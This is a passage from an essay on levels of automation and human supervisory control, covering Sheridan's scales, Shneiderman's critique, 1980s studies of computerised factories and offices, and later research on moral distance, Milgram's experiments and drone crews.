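The wording of the veto also changed, from "plenty of time" to stop the action in 1978 to only a "restricted time" by 2014. The later wording would fit both a ten-minute veto and a two-second one, although an operator could hardly check three settings in two seconds. A designer therefore can't tell from the rung alone whether the operator has any real power to stop the machine.

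A system may also change its level of automation while it is running. In 2014 Sheridan distinguished between adaptable automation, which a person has to switch between modes, and adaptive automation, which switches by itself when speed, altitude or traffic density changes. Adaptive automation could help an overloaded controller by taking over, but it would need a quick and reliable measure of workload, and designers would have to decide how long it should wait before it steps in. Sheridan judged that almost all aviation automation was still adaptable.

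### Whether one scale is enough

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the scale misled a generation of designers. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a single scale from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control for the person. He finds the same mistake in the six levels that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles, and admits he repeated it in one of his own textbooks.

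His alternative puts automation on one axis and human control on another. A piano gives the player a lot of control with little automation. An airbag is highly automated and leaves the driver no control, since nobody could react in time. A mousetrap has little of either. He argues that designers should usually aim for a lot of both, as in a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places.

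He also warns against going too far in either direction. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX left an automatic control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. But aircraft also have interlocks that stop a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor confirms that the plane is on the ground, and few people would want to give pilots back the freedom to make that mistake.

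Shneiderman is right that automation and human control can both be high over a whole activity, and Sheridan's own laboratory is a good example. The computer moved the SUPERMAN arm through every step of the nut routine, while the operator chose the steps, set the force and could stop the arm.

For a single decision, however, the trade-off remains. Either the temperature can go above 435 degrees without the operator's consent or it can't, and a second axis doesn't change that. The surgical robot avoids the trade-off because the surgeon decides where to cut and the machine helps make the cut accurate. A designer who wants high control and high automation still has to settle who makes each decision. The ten rungs are useful for that, as long as nobody uses one number to describe an entire aircraft or refinery.

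Sheridan also moved in this direction. In a 2000 paper with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, he divided a task into four stages, which were acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A refinery could then let a computer collect all the readings automatically but only recommend how to respond to them. Shneiderman accepts that the stages refined the scale but thinks it still presents full automation as the goal. That seems unfair to Sheridan, who in 2014 took the research to favour a level between full automation and full human control, though it may accurately describe how other people read him. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected", and in a 2012 report the US Defense Science Board called them unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

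### Two groups of experts

IFAC's own specialists also disagreed about how far to automate. At the Budapest congress of 1984, Sheridan ran a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts normally answers questions, sees a summary of the replies and answers again. His twenty experts came from the committee on social effects and a working group on man-machine systems. According to Martin and colleagues, he wanted to find out how they differed over creating good working conditions in industrial operations.

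The man-machine specialists and the social-effects specialists differed widely. The man-machine specialists regarded technical development as deterministic, and their social objective was control. When a new system arrived in a factory, they thought in terms of implementing it, and they wanted quantitative data from experiments. The social-effects specialists thought that technical development interacted with its surroundings, and their social objective was emancipation. They thought about a new system in terms of workers' participation and preferred qualitative data that a researcher has to interpret.

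They also disagreed about human variation, which the man-machine specialists considered a nuisance and the social-effects specialists considered an asset. If two operators respond differently to the same alarm, an engineer trying to predict the behaviour of the whole system has to treat the difference as scatter around an average. But one operator may have noticed something the designers missed, and a plant that trains both to respond identically would lose that insight.

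Jan Forslin interpreted the results at the next congress, in Munich in 1987. In the scheme that Martin and colleagues reproduce, a psychological difference between the two groups underlies all the others. The man-machine specialists have a need for control, while the social-effects specialists have a need for less control.

This reading is hard to accept on the evidence of twenty people. Training and daily work could explain much of the pattern, since someone who has to predict whether a pilot can keep an aircraft steady needs numbers, whatever his personality. The labels are also suspect. Under the scheme, the man-machine group treats "man as appendix", but few engineers would describe their own opinion that way. Even if temperament explained why people chose a side, it would not show which side was right about a particular control room.

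Martin and colleagues observed that the division between the two approaches was already weakening as more people combined them. They proposed designing from the outside in. A team would first decide how to divide the work among people, then how to divide functions between people and machines, and finally design the hardware and software. This order lets the social-effects group influence decisions before they are settled, but the man-machine engineers must then work with a division of labour that their equipment may not suit.

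### Sheridan's four dilemmas

Sheridan described the two groups more kindly in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, which he seems to have written for a conference in Venice in 1988. In his description, one group was objective about the relationship between people and machines, and the other advocated for the people. He thought both viewpoints were essential and very difficult to combine. In a sense, Sheridan belonged to both groups, because he had modelled operators mathematically and written about their alienation.

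Sheridan thought telerobots had sharpened four old dilemmas. One was objectivity against advocacy, and another was how to deal with human error. Some people wanted to eradicate error by applying the same probabilistic risk analysis to workers as to machine parts. Others wanted to tolerate some variation because operators regularly meet new problems and have to solve them by trial and error while the plant is running. Sheridan reported that many analysts of industrial accidents took the tolerant view, believing that operators with more freedom to make small errors would have discovered what was going wrong in time to prevent the large ones.

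That argument depends on the small errors being recoverable. An operator can safely learn by raising a temperature one degree and watching the result, but there may be no safe way to experiment with a valve that protects a reactor. Legal risk also discouraged experimentation. Sheridan noted that lawsuits against professionals in the United States had reached a record level, so companies took great care to follow accepted standards. An operator who departed from the procedure might save the plant, but if the decision was wrong, a court would have an obvious person to blame.

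Another dilemma, which Sheridan called determinism versus free will, was how to judge whether a system is good. When a person steered a machine by hand, engineers could take the goal as given and measure how closely the person kept to it, but a supervisor sets the goals. Sheridan saw that artificial intelligence researchers were already trying to automate planning as well, and suggested that the last human role might be to decide what is valuable. He knew nobody who claimed that a computer could do that.

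But a computer that recommends the best action needs some measure of "best". Economists use a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number so that a program can compare them. In a refinery, the formula would have to set how much extra petrol justifies a slightly higher chance of coke in the flasher. Psychologists had questioned whether classical utility theory could capture such preferences, and Sheridan thought it difficult or impossible to get a supervisor to state them exactly. The engineer must then either give up on having the program recommend anything or choose a formula himself, which means making part of the value judgement that was supposed to remain with the supervisor.

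The remaining dilemma was between the benefits of new technology and the alienation of workers, in all six senses of the word. One possible way to avoid alienation was to employ more skilled and better-educated workers, but Sheridan admitted that this "may not be economically, legally or ethically feasible".

He did not explain the three obstacles, but they are easy to imagine. Skilled people cost more, and the law may prevent a company from dismissing its present workers. Even where the law allowed it, replacing them with better-educated people would put them out of work and protect only their replacements from alienation.

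His preferred remedies were to educate the existing operators and involve them both in the decision to introduce the machines and in later decisions about how to use them. The oil-industry example suggests what participation could achieve. Operators did not understand or accept a set of simultaneous corrections that made no reference to the limits they worked by. An operator on the design team could have pointed this out before anyone wrote the program. Martin and colleagues wanted the output in a form that operators would recognise, or simpler calculations that needed less frequent updating.

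Participation takes time, however, and Martin and colleagues found that the usual deadlines for designing a plant left almost no time for such questions. They recommended a separate phase well before the project began, in which designers would study a similar plant already in operation and find out what its operators needed. The proposal is sensible, but someone has to fund months of study before the project has a budget.

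Sheridan's other remedy was to limit the automation. He ended the essay with the six-level scale and the question of how far to let the telerobot go, but didn't choose a level. In 2014 he preferred an intermediate level, which is not much more definite, since it could include both a computer that waits for approval and one that acts first and reports afterwards. He also said then that system developers needed a policy with clear guidelines on who has authority and who has responsibility.

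### Knowledge and authority

Martin and colleagues supplied a principle that such a policy could use. They held that a person can carry responsibility only if they have both the knowledge and skill to interpret the situation and act appropriately, and the authority and freedom to decide and act. They presented the first version of their paper at IFAC's congress in Tallinn in 1990, and *Automatica* published the revised text the following year.

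The conditions reveal a weakness in the ten rungs, which describe what the operator can decide and what he is told, but not what he understands. On the fifth rung, the refinery operator has full authority over the temperature because nothing happens until he approves, but his approval means very little if he cannot see why 439 degrees is safe. On the seventh rung, he may understand the change perfectly but have had no chance to prevent it. It would be unfair to hold him responsible for the decision in either case, at least if he had no way to get the missing knowledge or authority.

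Martin and colleagues report that operators whom companies still held responsible for process upsets tended to play safe and ignore the computer. This is a reasonable response from someone who will take the blame for advice he can't check, though a manager might see it as resistance to new technology. It also differs from the abandonment of responsibility that Sheridan described, because these operators still considered themselves responsible for the process.

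In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The official explanation was human failure, but Martin and colleagues treated the case as a warning about belief in automation. They argued that the ship had so many instruments that the people in charge could not cope with the complexity under stress. Under their two conditions, the officers had the authority to fire but not the mastery of the situation that should go with it.

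Their argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem is weaker. According to the theorem, certain formal systems of mathematics contain statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within the system. They conclude from this that a computer can never recognise an object for certain. But the theorem is about proof within mathematics, while the ship's crew had uncertain evidence about an aircraft, a problem people also face without computers. Their argument about complexity and stress does not depend on the theorem.

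The paper also includes an example of a company that gave workers both more knowledge and more authority. In 1985 Felten & Guilleaume had 567 employees at its works in Nordenham, Germany, which made electrical switchgear and motors. Sales had stagnated, and management did not think more automation could cut labour costs further. The company turned part of the mechanical workshop into a "production island", whose members set up the machines, made the products, looked after stock and routine maintenance, inspected quality and planned their own work up to a week ahead.

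After a year and a half, products passed through the workshop in half the time and output per person had risen by 25 per cent. Martin and colleagues add that the workers were proud of their work. The reorganisation changed many things at once and had no comparison group, so the gains may have come more from shorter waits between machines than from anyone's sense of responsibility. Still, the firm evidently gave workers on the shop floor more authority without losing output, and it then reorganised the rest of the workshop in the same way.

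The condition about knowledge is harder to meet when something happens that nobody has seen before. Martin and colleagues point out that large systems will produce more such events, and that training can cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Yet employers keep people in control rooms largely for these cases. An operator can hardly be certain of handling an event that the system's designers did not foresee, so a strict reading of the condition would excuse almost everyone from responsibility for the worst accidents. A more workable reading would require only that the operator had the general understanding, information and time to make a reasonable attempt.

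Martin and colleagues' greatest fear was that people in large systems would come to feel that "the system's in charge". In that case, they wrote, nobody would be in charge. They proposed a design principle that people are in charge and machines support the people who have to meet the objectives. They deliberately treated the question of whether people ought to be in charge as settled, because they did not consider it a technical one. Engineers would then have to work out where in the system people should be and how to train and help them.

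Martin and colleagues applied the two conditions to engineers as well. Most technical universities did not require students to learn about the social effects of technology, so engineers often lacked the knowledge to foresee what their products would do. Their authority was also limited, since an engineer might be able to design a good control panel but have no power to stop the company from exporting the product to a country where it would do harm. Martin and colleagues did not accept this as an excuse for inaction. They thought engineers could write social requirements into a design and refuse to work on projects with visible harmful effects that others were ignoring. They did not discuss what might happen to an engineer who refused.

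## What studies of computerised factories and offices found in the 1980s

While control engineers argued over how far to automate, other researchers interviewed people who already worked with computers. Their studies are the best contemporary test of Sheridan's list, although the researchers were pursuing their own questions. Most of the studies relied on interviews at a handful of workplaces, so they can show that a harm occurred, and sometimes why, but rarely how common it was.

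### Work behind the screen

Zuboff's *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981) drew on field work in several large organisations, though she gave no count of her interviews. People in very different jobs told her they could no longer handle their work or see what happened to it. A linotype operator used to see each line of type as soon as the machine produced it, but now typed into a terminal and had no idea where the letters went. A bank auditor no longer needed to visit the branches, because their accounts came to him on a screen. "I may be auditing, but I don't feel like I'm auditing," he said. These interviews support two of Sheridan's warnings, about separation from the task and the sense of not being productive.

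The studies also support what Sheridan wrote about mystification. One data analyst distrusted her bank's system so much that she repeated most of its calculations by hand, and her reports took almost twice as long. Staff at one bank branch kept filling in paper tickets after new terminals had made them unnecessary.

The clearest case of deskilling was among a group of bill collectors who had taken pride in knowing their accounts and in their techniques for persuading people to pay. A new system chose each account for them and updated the files every day, so nobody could keep an overview. The managers said they had tried to put the brains of Bill Smith, who had run collections for thirty years, into the computer. Smith believed that people no longer wanted to work. The company could have used his knowledge to advise the collectors, but it built a system that directed them. The managers' opinion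 of their staff therefore contributed at least as much to the loss of skill as the computer did.

Some collectors fell behind and keyed in work they had not done, so their managers saw high productivity figures that did not match the month's revenue. In another office, a worker said that correcting a mistake in the computer took so much red tape that people let it go, and hoped the bad information would persuade managers to "give us back the jobs". These workers knowingly left the records wrong, partly as a protest, so their behaviour only resembles the abandonment of responsibility that Sheridan feared.

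### The glass control room

Zuboff expanded the research into a book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), based on five years of work at eight workplaces. According to Management Today's review, *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), these included three pulp mills, a telephone company, offices that handled dental insurance claims and share transfers, a bank in Brazil and a drug company. The mills matter most here because they were continuous-process plants, where Blauner had expected automation to reduce alienation.

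Mill operators used to walk the floor and judge the process by its smell, sound and feel. After the mills installed computers, the operators sat above the floor in an air-conditioned glass room that kept out the noise, and watched meters and displays. At first they felt that they could "no longer see or touch their work", according to a passage from Zuboff's book quoted in Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* They also felt a loss of control and distrusted the data on their screens. An engineer told Zuboff that anyone who saw a dash on the screen had to relate it to a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Some operators made do with closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk.

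Zuboff met these people during the change, so some of their distress may have been temporary. She thought they now needed what she called intellective skill, the ability to work with abstractions, draw explicit inferences and reason through procedures. An operator who once felt that the pulp was too wet would have to infer it from several readings, and know which of them to doubt. Sheridan's word "deskilling" describes the loss of the old skill but leaves out this new one.

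The psychologist Donald Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the physical isolation of the glass room would be all right if operators still knew the critical states of whatever they were controlling. He sees mental isolation as the problem, and blames it on machines that give people too little feedback.

Norman's main evidence came from aviation. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer rather than the autopilot. The captain would have been doing just as little flying, but the first officer would probably have remarked that he was correcting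 more and more, and wondered why.

Norman also describes an accident without any automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft flew too low on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod and crashed. The first officer had called out the problem and received no answer, but this was not unusual, because the captain, who also ran the airline, hardly ever answered. This time the captain was incapacitated, and possibly already dead. In an earlier United Airlines study, captains in a simulator pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

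The Cape Cod crash shows that silence from a person or a machine can be dangerous. It doesn't clear automation of blame, because automatic equipment is silent far more often than a colleague would be. Norman argues persuasively that this is because a designer's job is finished once the device works, and a device can work well without keeping anyone informed.

Feedback also has to attract attention. An autopilot turns the pilots' own control wheel, so a crew could see that it was compensating for something. On one flight with a serious fuel leak, the pilots noticed the turned wheel only after the second officer had mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal simulator repeat of the incident, the second officer missed the wheel even though he had read the report. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that would comment on its work as a good colleague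 does. Designers could program a warning for a known problem but not for a slightly different one, and constant comments would be as irritating as a back-seat driver's.

If Norman is right, better design could remove much of what Sheridan called mystification, but it would do less to relieve boredom. Operators at the most advanced of Zuboff's mills lost concentration so badly that they had to log their work by hand, although they knew the computer already kept the same record.

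### Automating and informating

Zuboff's best-known idea is a distinction between two uses of the same computer. A company automates a job when it has a machine do the work faster and with more control, often with fewer people. The machine also produces data about what it is doing, and the company informates the job when it uses that data to help people understand the work better. A supermarket scanner, for example, speeds up the queue and records what customers buy. The shop could keep that record at head office, or show it to shop-floor staff and let them help decide what to order.

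Informating builds on automation, but automation doesn't guarantee it. The data appear whether or not anyone plans to use them. At one of the mills, operators began to replace their guesses about the cost of the process with hard figures, which they could not have learned by smelling the pulp. Sheridan usually treated a computer between a person and the work as a source of ignorance, but here it gave workers new knowledge.

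Companies often passed up this opportunity. Zuboff's main explanation was that managers' authority rests partly on knowing more than their subordinates, so an informed workforce threatens it. One worker told her that "management is afraid to let us learn too much about how this system operates". If Zuboff is right, Norman's remedy is incomplete, because operators may lack feedback when managers prefer them not to have it, as well as when designers forget to provide it.

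Management Today objected that Zuboff's case studies leave out the economic background, and that the need to make a profit explained the failures better than managers' stubbornness. This is partly unfair. In a passage Burton-Jones quotes, Zuboff says that the "web of economic logic" may be the most compelling reason for the emphasis on automation, because companies can often justify new technology only as a substitute for labour. The distinction still matters, because a company could perhaps train its managers to feel less threatened, but even a sympathetic manager would have to show savings in wages.

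The offices in the book fit Sheridan's list more closely than the mills do. Automation raised productivity by 105 per cent in one case, but clerks needed less knowledge and judgement, and the change had a "withering effect" on social life. At the drug company, though, computers brought people together, and users of a conferencing network formed close relationships with colleagues they had never met. Desocialization therefore seems to depend a good deal on what people use the computer for. Even at the drug company, the network worked less well between ranks, because staff took every remark a manager typed as policy or an order.

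The book's fame is weak evidence that its theory is correct. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in nine leading information-systems journals that cited the book, and classed 153 of the citations as cursory.

### The same machines under different arrangements

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, looked at four groups of manufacturers for a 1984 report. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* describes two researchers' visits of three to eight days to a maker of farm equipment, an aircraft company and a car plant, and shorter visits to seven small metalworking shops in Connecticut. The researchers interviewed 35 people in the small shops, 62 managers, engineers and workers at the aircraft company, and smaller groups of workers elsewhere. OTA chose companies with advanced automation, and managers or unions picked many of the interviewees,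 so the results show a range of reactions but cannot give reliable percentages.

In the small shops with numerical control, a program now guided the cutting tool, and usually somebody away from the shop floor wrote it. Skilled machinists who only ran the programs found the work boring, and one said that a chimpanzee could push the button. Only the skilled machinists who did some of the programming felt positive about the work. Since the equipment allowed operators to program at least the simpler parts, the boredom came largely from how the owners had divided the work.

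The owners divided the work that way because they wanted predictable costs and delivery times, and one was tired of begging skilled men to stay when they refused to work nights or Saturdays. This is close to the separation of planning from execution that Braverman described, but his account fits maintenance workers badly, because they found their jobs more varied and demanding than before. An electrician at the farm-equipment company called the new technology "scary as hell" but loved it.

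Better training would have helped with what Sheridan called technological illiteracy. Machinists at the aircraft company wanted to learn, but they complained that its evening classes did not cover their own machines. One compared himself to a DC-3 pilot who had been taken to a 747 and told to ask the man in the next seat.

The findings also support Sheridan's warning about erratic workload. The farm-equipment company had linked several machine tools into one computer-controlled system. Its operators struggled to stay alert during quiet periods, then came under great pressure when something broke, because a fault in one machine could stop the others. OTA qualifies this with Robert Karasek's research on Swedish and American men, which found that strain came from heavy demands combined with little freedom to make decisions, rather than from heavy demands alone. An operator with the authority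 to stop the line might therefore find the same emergency less stressful.

The car plant shows most clearly how much depended on management. Robots had taken over spot welding, which used to shower workers with sparks. But people who prepared parts for the welding line, and had once worked at their own pace, now had to keep up with the line. Management had arranged the stages in series, with little space to store parts between them, and then stored even fewer parts than the space allowed. If one stage stopped, the next soon ran out of parts, and afterwards everyone had to hurry to catch up. In one area, the annual turnover of first-line supervisors was 150 per cent.

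OTA attributed these problems to the system's design and operating practices, not to the robots. The machine set the pace because management kept the stock of parts small, believing this would produce a steadier flow and better quality. A larger stock would have given workers some freedom over their pace, but would probably have had drawbacks. Of all the evidence from the decade, this comes nearest to what Sheridan meant by enslavement.

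Centralization appeared in all four case studies, and managers openly wanted it. At the aircraft company, a control room monitored 66 machines and showed supervisors which were running slowly or had stopped. One machinist said it was like having a television camera looking over his shoulder. Workers seemed to accept the system fairly widely, partly because the company had agreed with the union not to discipline anyone on the basis of its data. Individual supervisors could still apply informal pressure, but the agreement shows that a company can collect information centrally without using it against workers.

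Isolation was less common in these factories than Sheridan's list suggests. Machinists depended more on programmers and toolmakers, and electricians and mechanics had to diagnose faults together. Some workers probably disliked relying on so many people, though that is different from feeling isolated.

### One robot and three operators

*The Human Side of Robotics* (Argote, Goodman and Schkade, 1983) compares one factory department before and after a machine arrived, which the other studies do not do. The factory forged and machined metal alloys. It had about 1,000 workers and no union, and relations with management appeared to be good. In 1981 it put its first robot in a department of 40 people to load and unload two milling machines.

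The researchers interviewed 37 of the department's workers about ten weeks before the robot started work, and 25 of them again about ten weeks after. They also observed the department, gave workers a satisfaction questionnaire and spoke to about 30 others, including supervisors and engineers.

People became less optimistic about the robot after it arrived. Beforehand, 11 per cent thought it would increase the chance of an accident, and afterwards 29 per cent thought it had. More people also came to believe that it raised costs and lowered quality. The researchers did not check these opinions against company records. The robot was also very new, and workers might have judged it more kindly after a year.

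Three people operated the robot, one on each shift. They no longer lifted metal bars all day, but had to set up three machines, program the robot and watch for problems. All three said the job needed more skill, which contradicts Sheridan's expectation of deskilling. They also felt more responsibility, because management wanted the robot to run and the operators had to keep it going. That contradicts his expectation that operators would abandon responsibility, at least in this early period, when the robot was a novelty and its operators had volunteered and received a lot of recognition.

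Other results support Sheridan's warnings. The operators felt more stress and had less chance to talk to anyone. Sheridan worried mainly that machines would replace an operator's colleagues, but these operators still had the rest of the department around them. They were isolated because supervising the robot took so much concentration that they could not hold a conversation.

Workers' reactions to the robot also gave some support to Sheridan's idea that a powerful machine could intimidate people. Before the robot started, workers speculated about whether a particularly quick operator could beat it. Ten weeks after it started, they seemed resigned to losing because the robot worked through lunch. The operators saw it as a competitor even though they controlled it.

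The company had tried to explain the robot through an open house, notices and discussions at weekly meetings. The meetings reached 89 per cent of the workers but improved their understanding only a little. Demonstrations helped more but reached fewer than half. Many workers said they had learned about robots from *Star Wars* and television.

Sheridan also wanted workers to take part in decisions about new machines. The workers here had no say in whether to bring in the robot, where to put it or who would run it. They would have liked a little influence over whether it came and who ran it, but did not think they should decide where it went. The company could probably have met this modest demand without much difficulty.

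### Satisfied workers and alienated ones

Argote and colleagues found that the three operators were about as satisfied with most aspects of their jobs as before, despite the added stress and isolation. Three people are too few for a general conclusion, but their case illustrates a problem that divided sociologists in the 1980s.

Hull, Friedman and Rogers studied how advanced technology affected the organisation and experience of blue-collar work. Their results favoured Blauner and seemed to cast serious doubt on Marxist predictions of lost skill and growing alienation. In *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation*, Vallas and Yarrow (1987) replied that the three researchers had measured alienation by asking about job satisfaction, which is not what Marx meant by it. Vallas and Yarrow also objected that the study ignored relations between workers and managers in the workplaces that adopted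 the technology, and treated technology as beyond society's influence. They saw the outcome of technological change as open and dependent on relations between workers and management and among workers.

The objection about satisfaction is strong, and OTA's interviews suggest another reason for it. Some machinists with only two or three years' experience were less bored by numerical control than those who had spent years on conventional machines. A shop that replaced its veterans with newcomers could therefore have a more satisfied workforce even as its jobs came to require less skill.

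But the objection doesn't prove that Braverman was right. If a satisfaction score can't measure alienation, the results don't show whether alienation rose or fell. Satisfaction is still relevant to Sheridan's list, since a worker who enjoys the job probably doesn't feel enslaved by it.

Vallas (1988), in *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, then tried to settle the argument with a different measure, using official statistics on occupations in the US communications industry and a survey about the content of people's jobs. The results partly supported both sides. Jobs had become more skilled between 1950 and 1980, as Blauner's supporters would expect. More recently, however, people in more automated workplaces tended to have less autonomy and less demanding work, though the effects differed between occupations.

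This is better evidence on skill than a satisfaction score, since it concerns what people do at work. But the industry was moving quickly into a competitive market at the time, which could have changed jobs even without new machines. Automation might also be linked to undemanding work because companies find such work easier to automate. The findings may not apply to other industries.

A later review by the US National Research Council, *Emerging Technologies in Work Design* (Attewell, Huey and colleagues, 1995), helps to explain why the studies disagreed about skill. It concludes that automation tends to divide a workforce into a few people with challenging jobs and a larger number whose jobs require little training. Studies of repairers and machine minders in the same factory could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

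Computers could also broaden office jobs, the opposite of what happened to Zuboff's bill collectors. When companies linked their databases, one clerk could check a customer's credit, find the goods, arrange delivery and send the bill, steps that separate clerks had once handled. Some machinists could no longer feel the vibration of a cut because heavy metal hoods covered the new machines, so they learned to hear when a cut was going wrong.

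The studies are least conclusive about unemployment. OTA reported substantial layoffs at all three large companies, and many workers there blamed automation. But demand for farm equipment and aircraft was slack at the time, so some of the jobs would probably have been lost anyway. Attewell and colleagues judged that automation had generally not raised unemployment in the United States, because new jobs had replaced the old ones, though a laid-off machinist might not have been able to get one of the new jobs.

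The threat of unemployment was real to the people OTA interviewed, but it did not always make them resist the machines. One man had applied to work on the computer-controlled system at the farm-equipment company partly because he feared being left behind. He said that anyone with fifteen years to go before retirement who stayed away from it would end up sweeping floors.

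## Remote control, distance and responsibility, 1990s to 2020s

Most workers in the 1980s studies were in the same building as the machines they supervised. Later researchers studied operators thousands of miles from the results of their work, and computers whose advice could affect whether somebody lived. Their findings bear on two of Sheridan's claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that distance makes people care less about the consequences of what they do, and the second is that people give up responsibility when a computer makes decisions for them.

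Either claim could be true without the other. Someone who steers a mechanical arm by hand from another continent still makes every decision. A doctor standing beside the patient may follow a computer's recommendation without thinking about it.

### The moral buffer

In the early 2000s Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, taught MIT's course on human supervisory control. Her lecture slides, which MIT OpenCourseWare published, include a chart of soldiers' resistance to killing at different distances and a display for redirecting missiles in flight. Older missiles needed months of planning, and nobody could redirect them after launch. With the newer kind, an officer more than 1,000 miles away might choose a new target within minutes.

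In *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), Cummings noted that such weapons need a person only when the goal changes. She feared that the screen could become a "moral buffer", a form of psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves morally from their actions. She developed the idea in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). In her account, moral buffers come mainly from the remoteness that a screen creates and from a tendency to treat the computer as having made the decision. The term therefore covers both of Sheridan's claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

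Cummings thought even small design choices could contribute to detachment. One military planning program had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She suspected the dog made planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning, though she admitted that someone might defend it as a way to reduce stress. She did not test whether the dog made planners less careful.

Some of her evidence on distance came from the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported virtually no refusals to fire from long range but a significant number in hand-to-hand combat. However, soldiers fighting hand to hand also fear for their own lives, and may hold back for that reason.

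Cummings also used the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told a volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake in a memory test. The learner was an actor and felt nothing, but the teacher did not know this. Cummings wrote in both her slides and her 2006 article that 70 per cent of teachers refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35 per cent when he was out of contact.

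Milgram actually tested four degrees of closeness, with 40 people at each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, reproduce his counts.

| Position of the learner | Teachers who continued to 450 volts | Teachers who stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| In another room, without crying out | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| In another room, with audible protests | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
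| In the same room, with the teacher holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

The 70 per cent figure therefore applies to teachers who had to hold the learner's hand down. When he was only in the same room, 60 per cent stopped. "Refused" is also a little misleading, because people who stopped before 450 volts had usually given many shocks already.

The corrected figures still suggest that distance matters, perhaps because it is harder to hurt somebody who can see who is doing it. A lack of information may not be the reason. Teachers who heard the learner protest through the wall could tell that he was suffering, yet only one more of them stopped. Another nine stopped when he was in the room.

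Milgram ran these conditions one after another, so they could have differed in other ways. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb avoided this problem by randomly assigning 160 people to four arrangements of rooms, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). For ethical reasons, they ended the test at the tenth shock, marked 150 volts. With the learner in the same room, 57 of 80 people obeyed every order, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. Distance again made people more obedient, though most obeyed in both cases. These proportions are not comparable with Milgram's, because his teachers had many more chances to stop.

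Another of Milgram's variations bears more on responsibility than on distance. The volunteer only read out the questions, while a supposed fellow volunteer gave the shocks. The learner was in the next room and could be heard protesting, as in the second row of the table, but 37 of 40 people continued to the end instead of 25. Dividing the job increased obedience more than bringing the learner into the room reduced it. The volunteer also had company in this version, which may have made objecting harder. Still, the result is worrying for supervisory control, which always divides a job between a person who gives instructions and a machine that carries them out.

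The Psychologist reports that Milgram also had the experimenter say, whenever a teacher challenged him, that he himself was responsible for anything that happened to the learner. The experimenter could give this assurance at every distance, so it probably doesn't explain the differences in the table, but it may have raised obedience throughout.

### Crews who watch from far away

Armed drones gave researchers a chance to test whether distance reliably dulls concern, by studying whether people who kill from another continent are troubled by it. US Air Force crews can fly Predator and Reaper drones from bases at home while they watch the battlefield on live video.

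These crews may be far from their targets yet know them well. WRVO (2011) reported that they could watch the same piece of ground for days or even months, and see people with their families, before receiving an order to shoot. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, described in Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* how he would watch a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed the goats, then walk two compounds over and build a bomb. The pilot of a fast jet passing overhead would probably have seen only the compound.

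Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 drone operators anonymously and found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). This was well below the 10 to 18 per cent that other studies had found among personnel returning from deployment, but above the rate of less than 1 per cent in drone operators' medical records. The response rate was only 49 per cent, and the operators who did not respond may have been better or worse off.

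Soldiers in the field also have reason to fear for their own lives, so the lower rate among operators doesn't show that distance made them care less. Exhaustion may account for some of the operators' symptoms, which were more common among those who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent more than two years in the post. The symptoms therefore don't prove that the operators were concerned for the people on the screen.

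A later survey addresses responsibility more directly. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened, of whom 6.15 per cent met the criteria. How often they had felt they shared responsibility for the injury or death of bystanders predicted their symptoms. Some people evidently do feel responsible for deaths on the other side of the world. But the survey can't establish whether the feeling or the symptoms came first, since people who are already suffering may look back and blame themselves more.

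Guilt was not the only source of distress, since crews who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders also tended to have more symptoms. Yackley found the aftermath of a missile strike less traumatic than what people on the ground did to one another. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews preliminary evidence that crews who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than crews who only watch, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar.

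The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that communications technology tends to create moral distance, but in *The tragedy of the master* (2015) he allows that some remotely operated systems may bridge it. This view fits the evidence better than a general rule that physical distance creates moral distance. An officer who redirects a missile on a map may be as far from the target as a drone crew, but only the crew has watched the man feed his goats. Sheridan's worry about distance seems reasonable for the officer but too simple for the crew.

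Designers could give drone crews a less detailed picture, which might spare them some distress but might also make it easier for them to kill without thinking.

### Who feels in control

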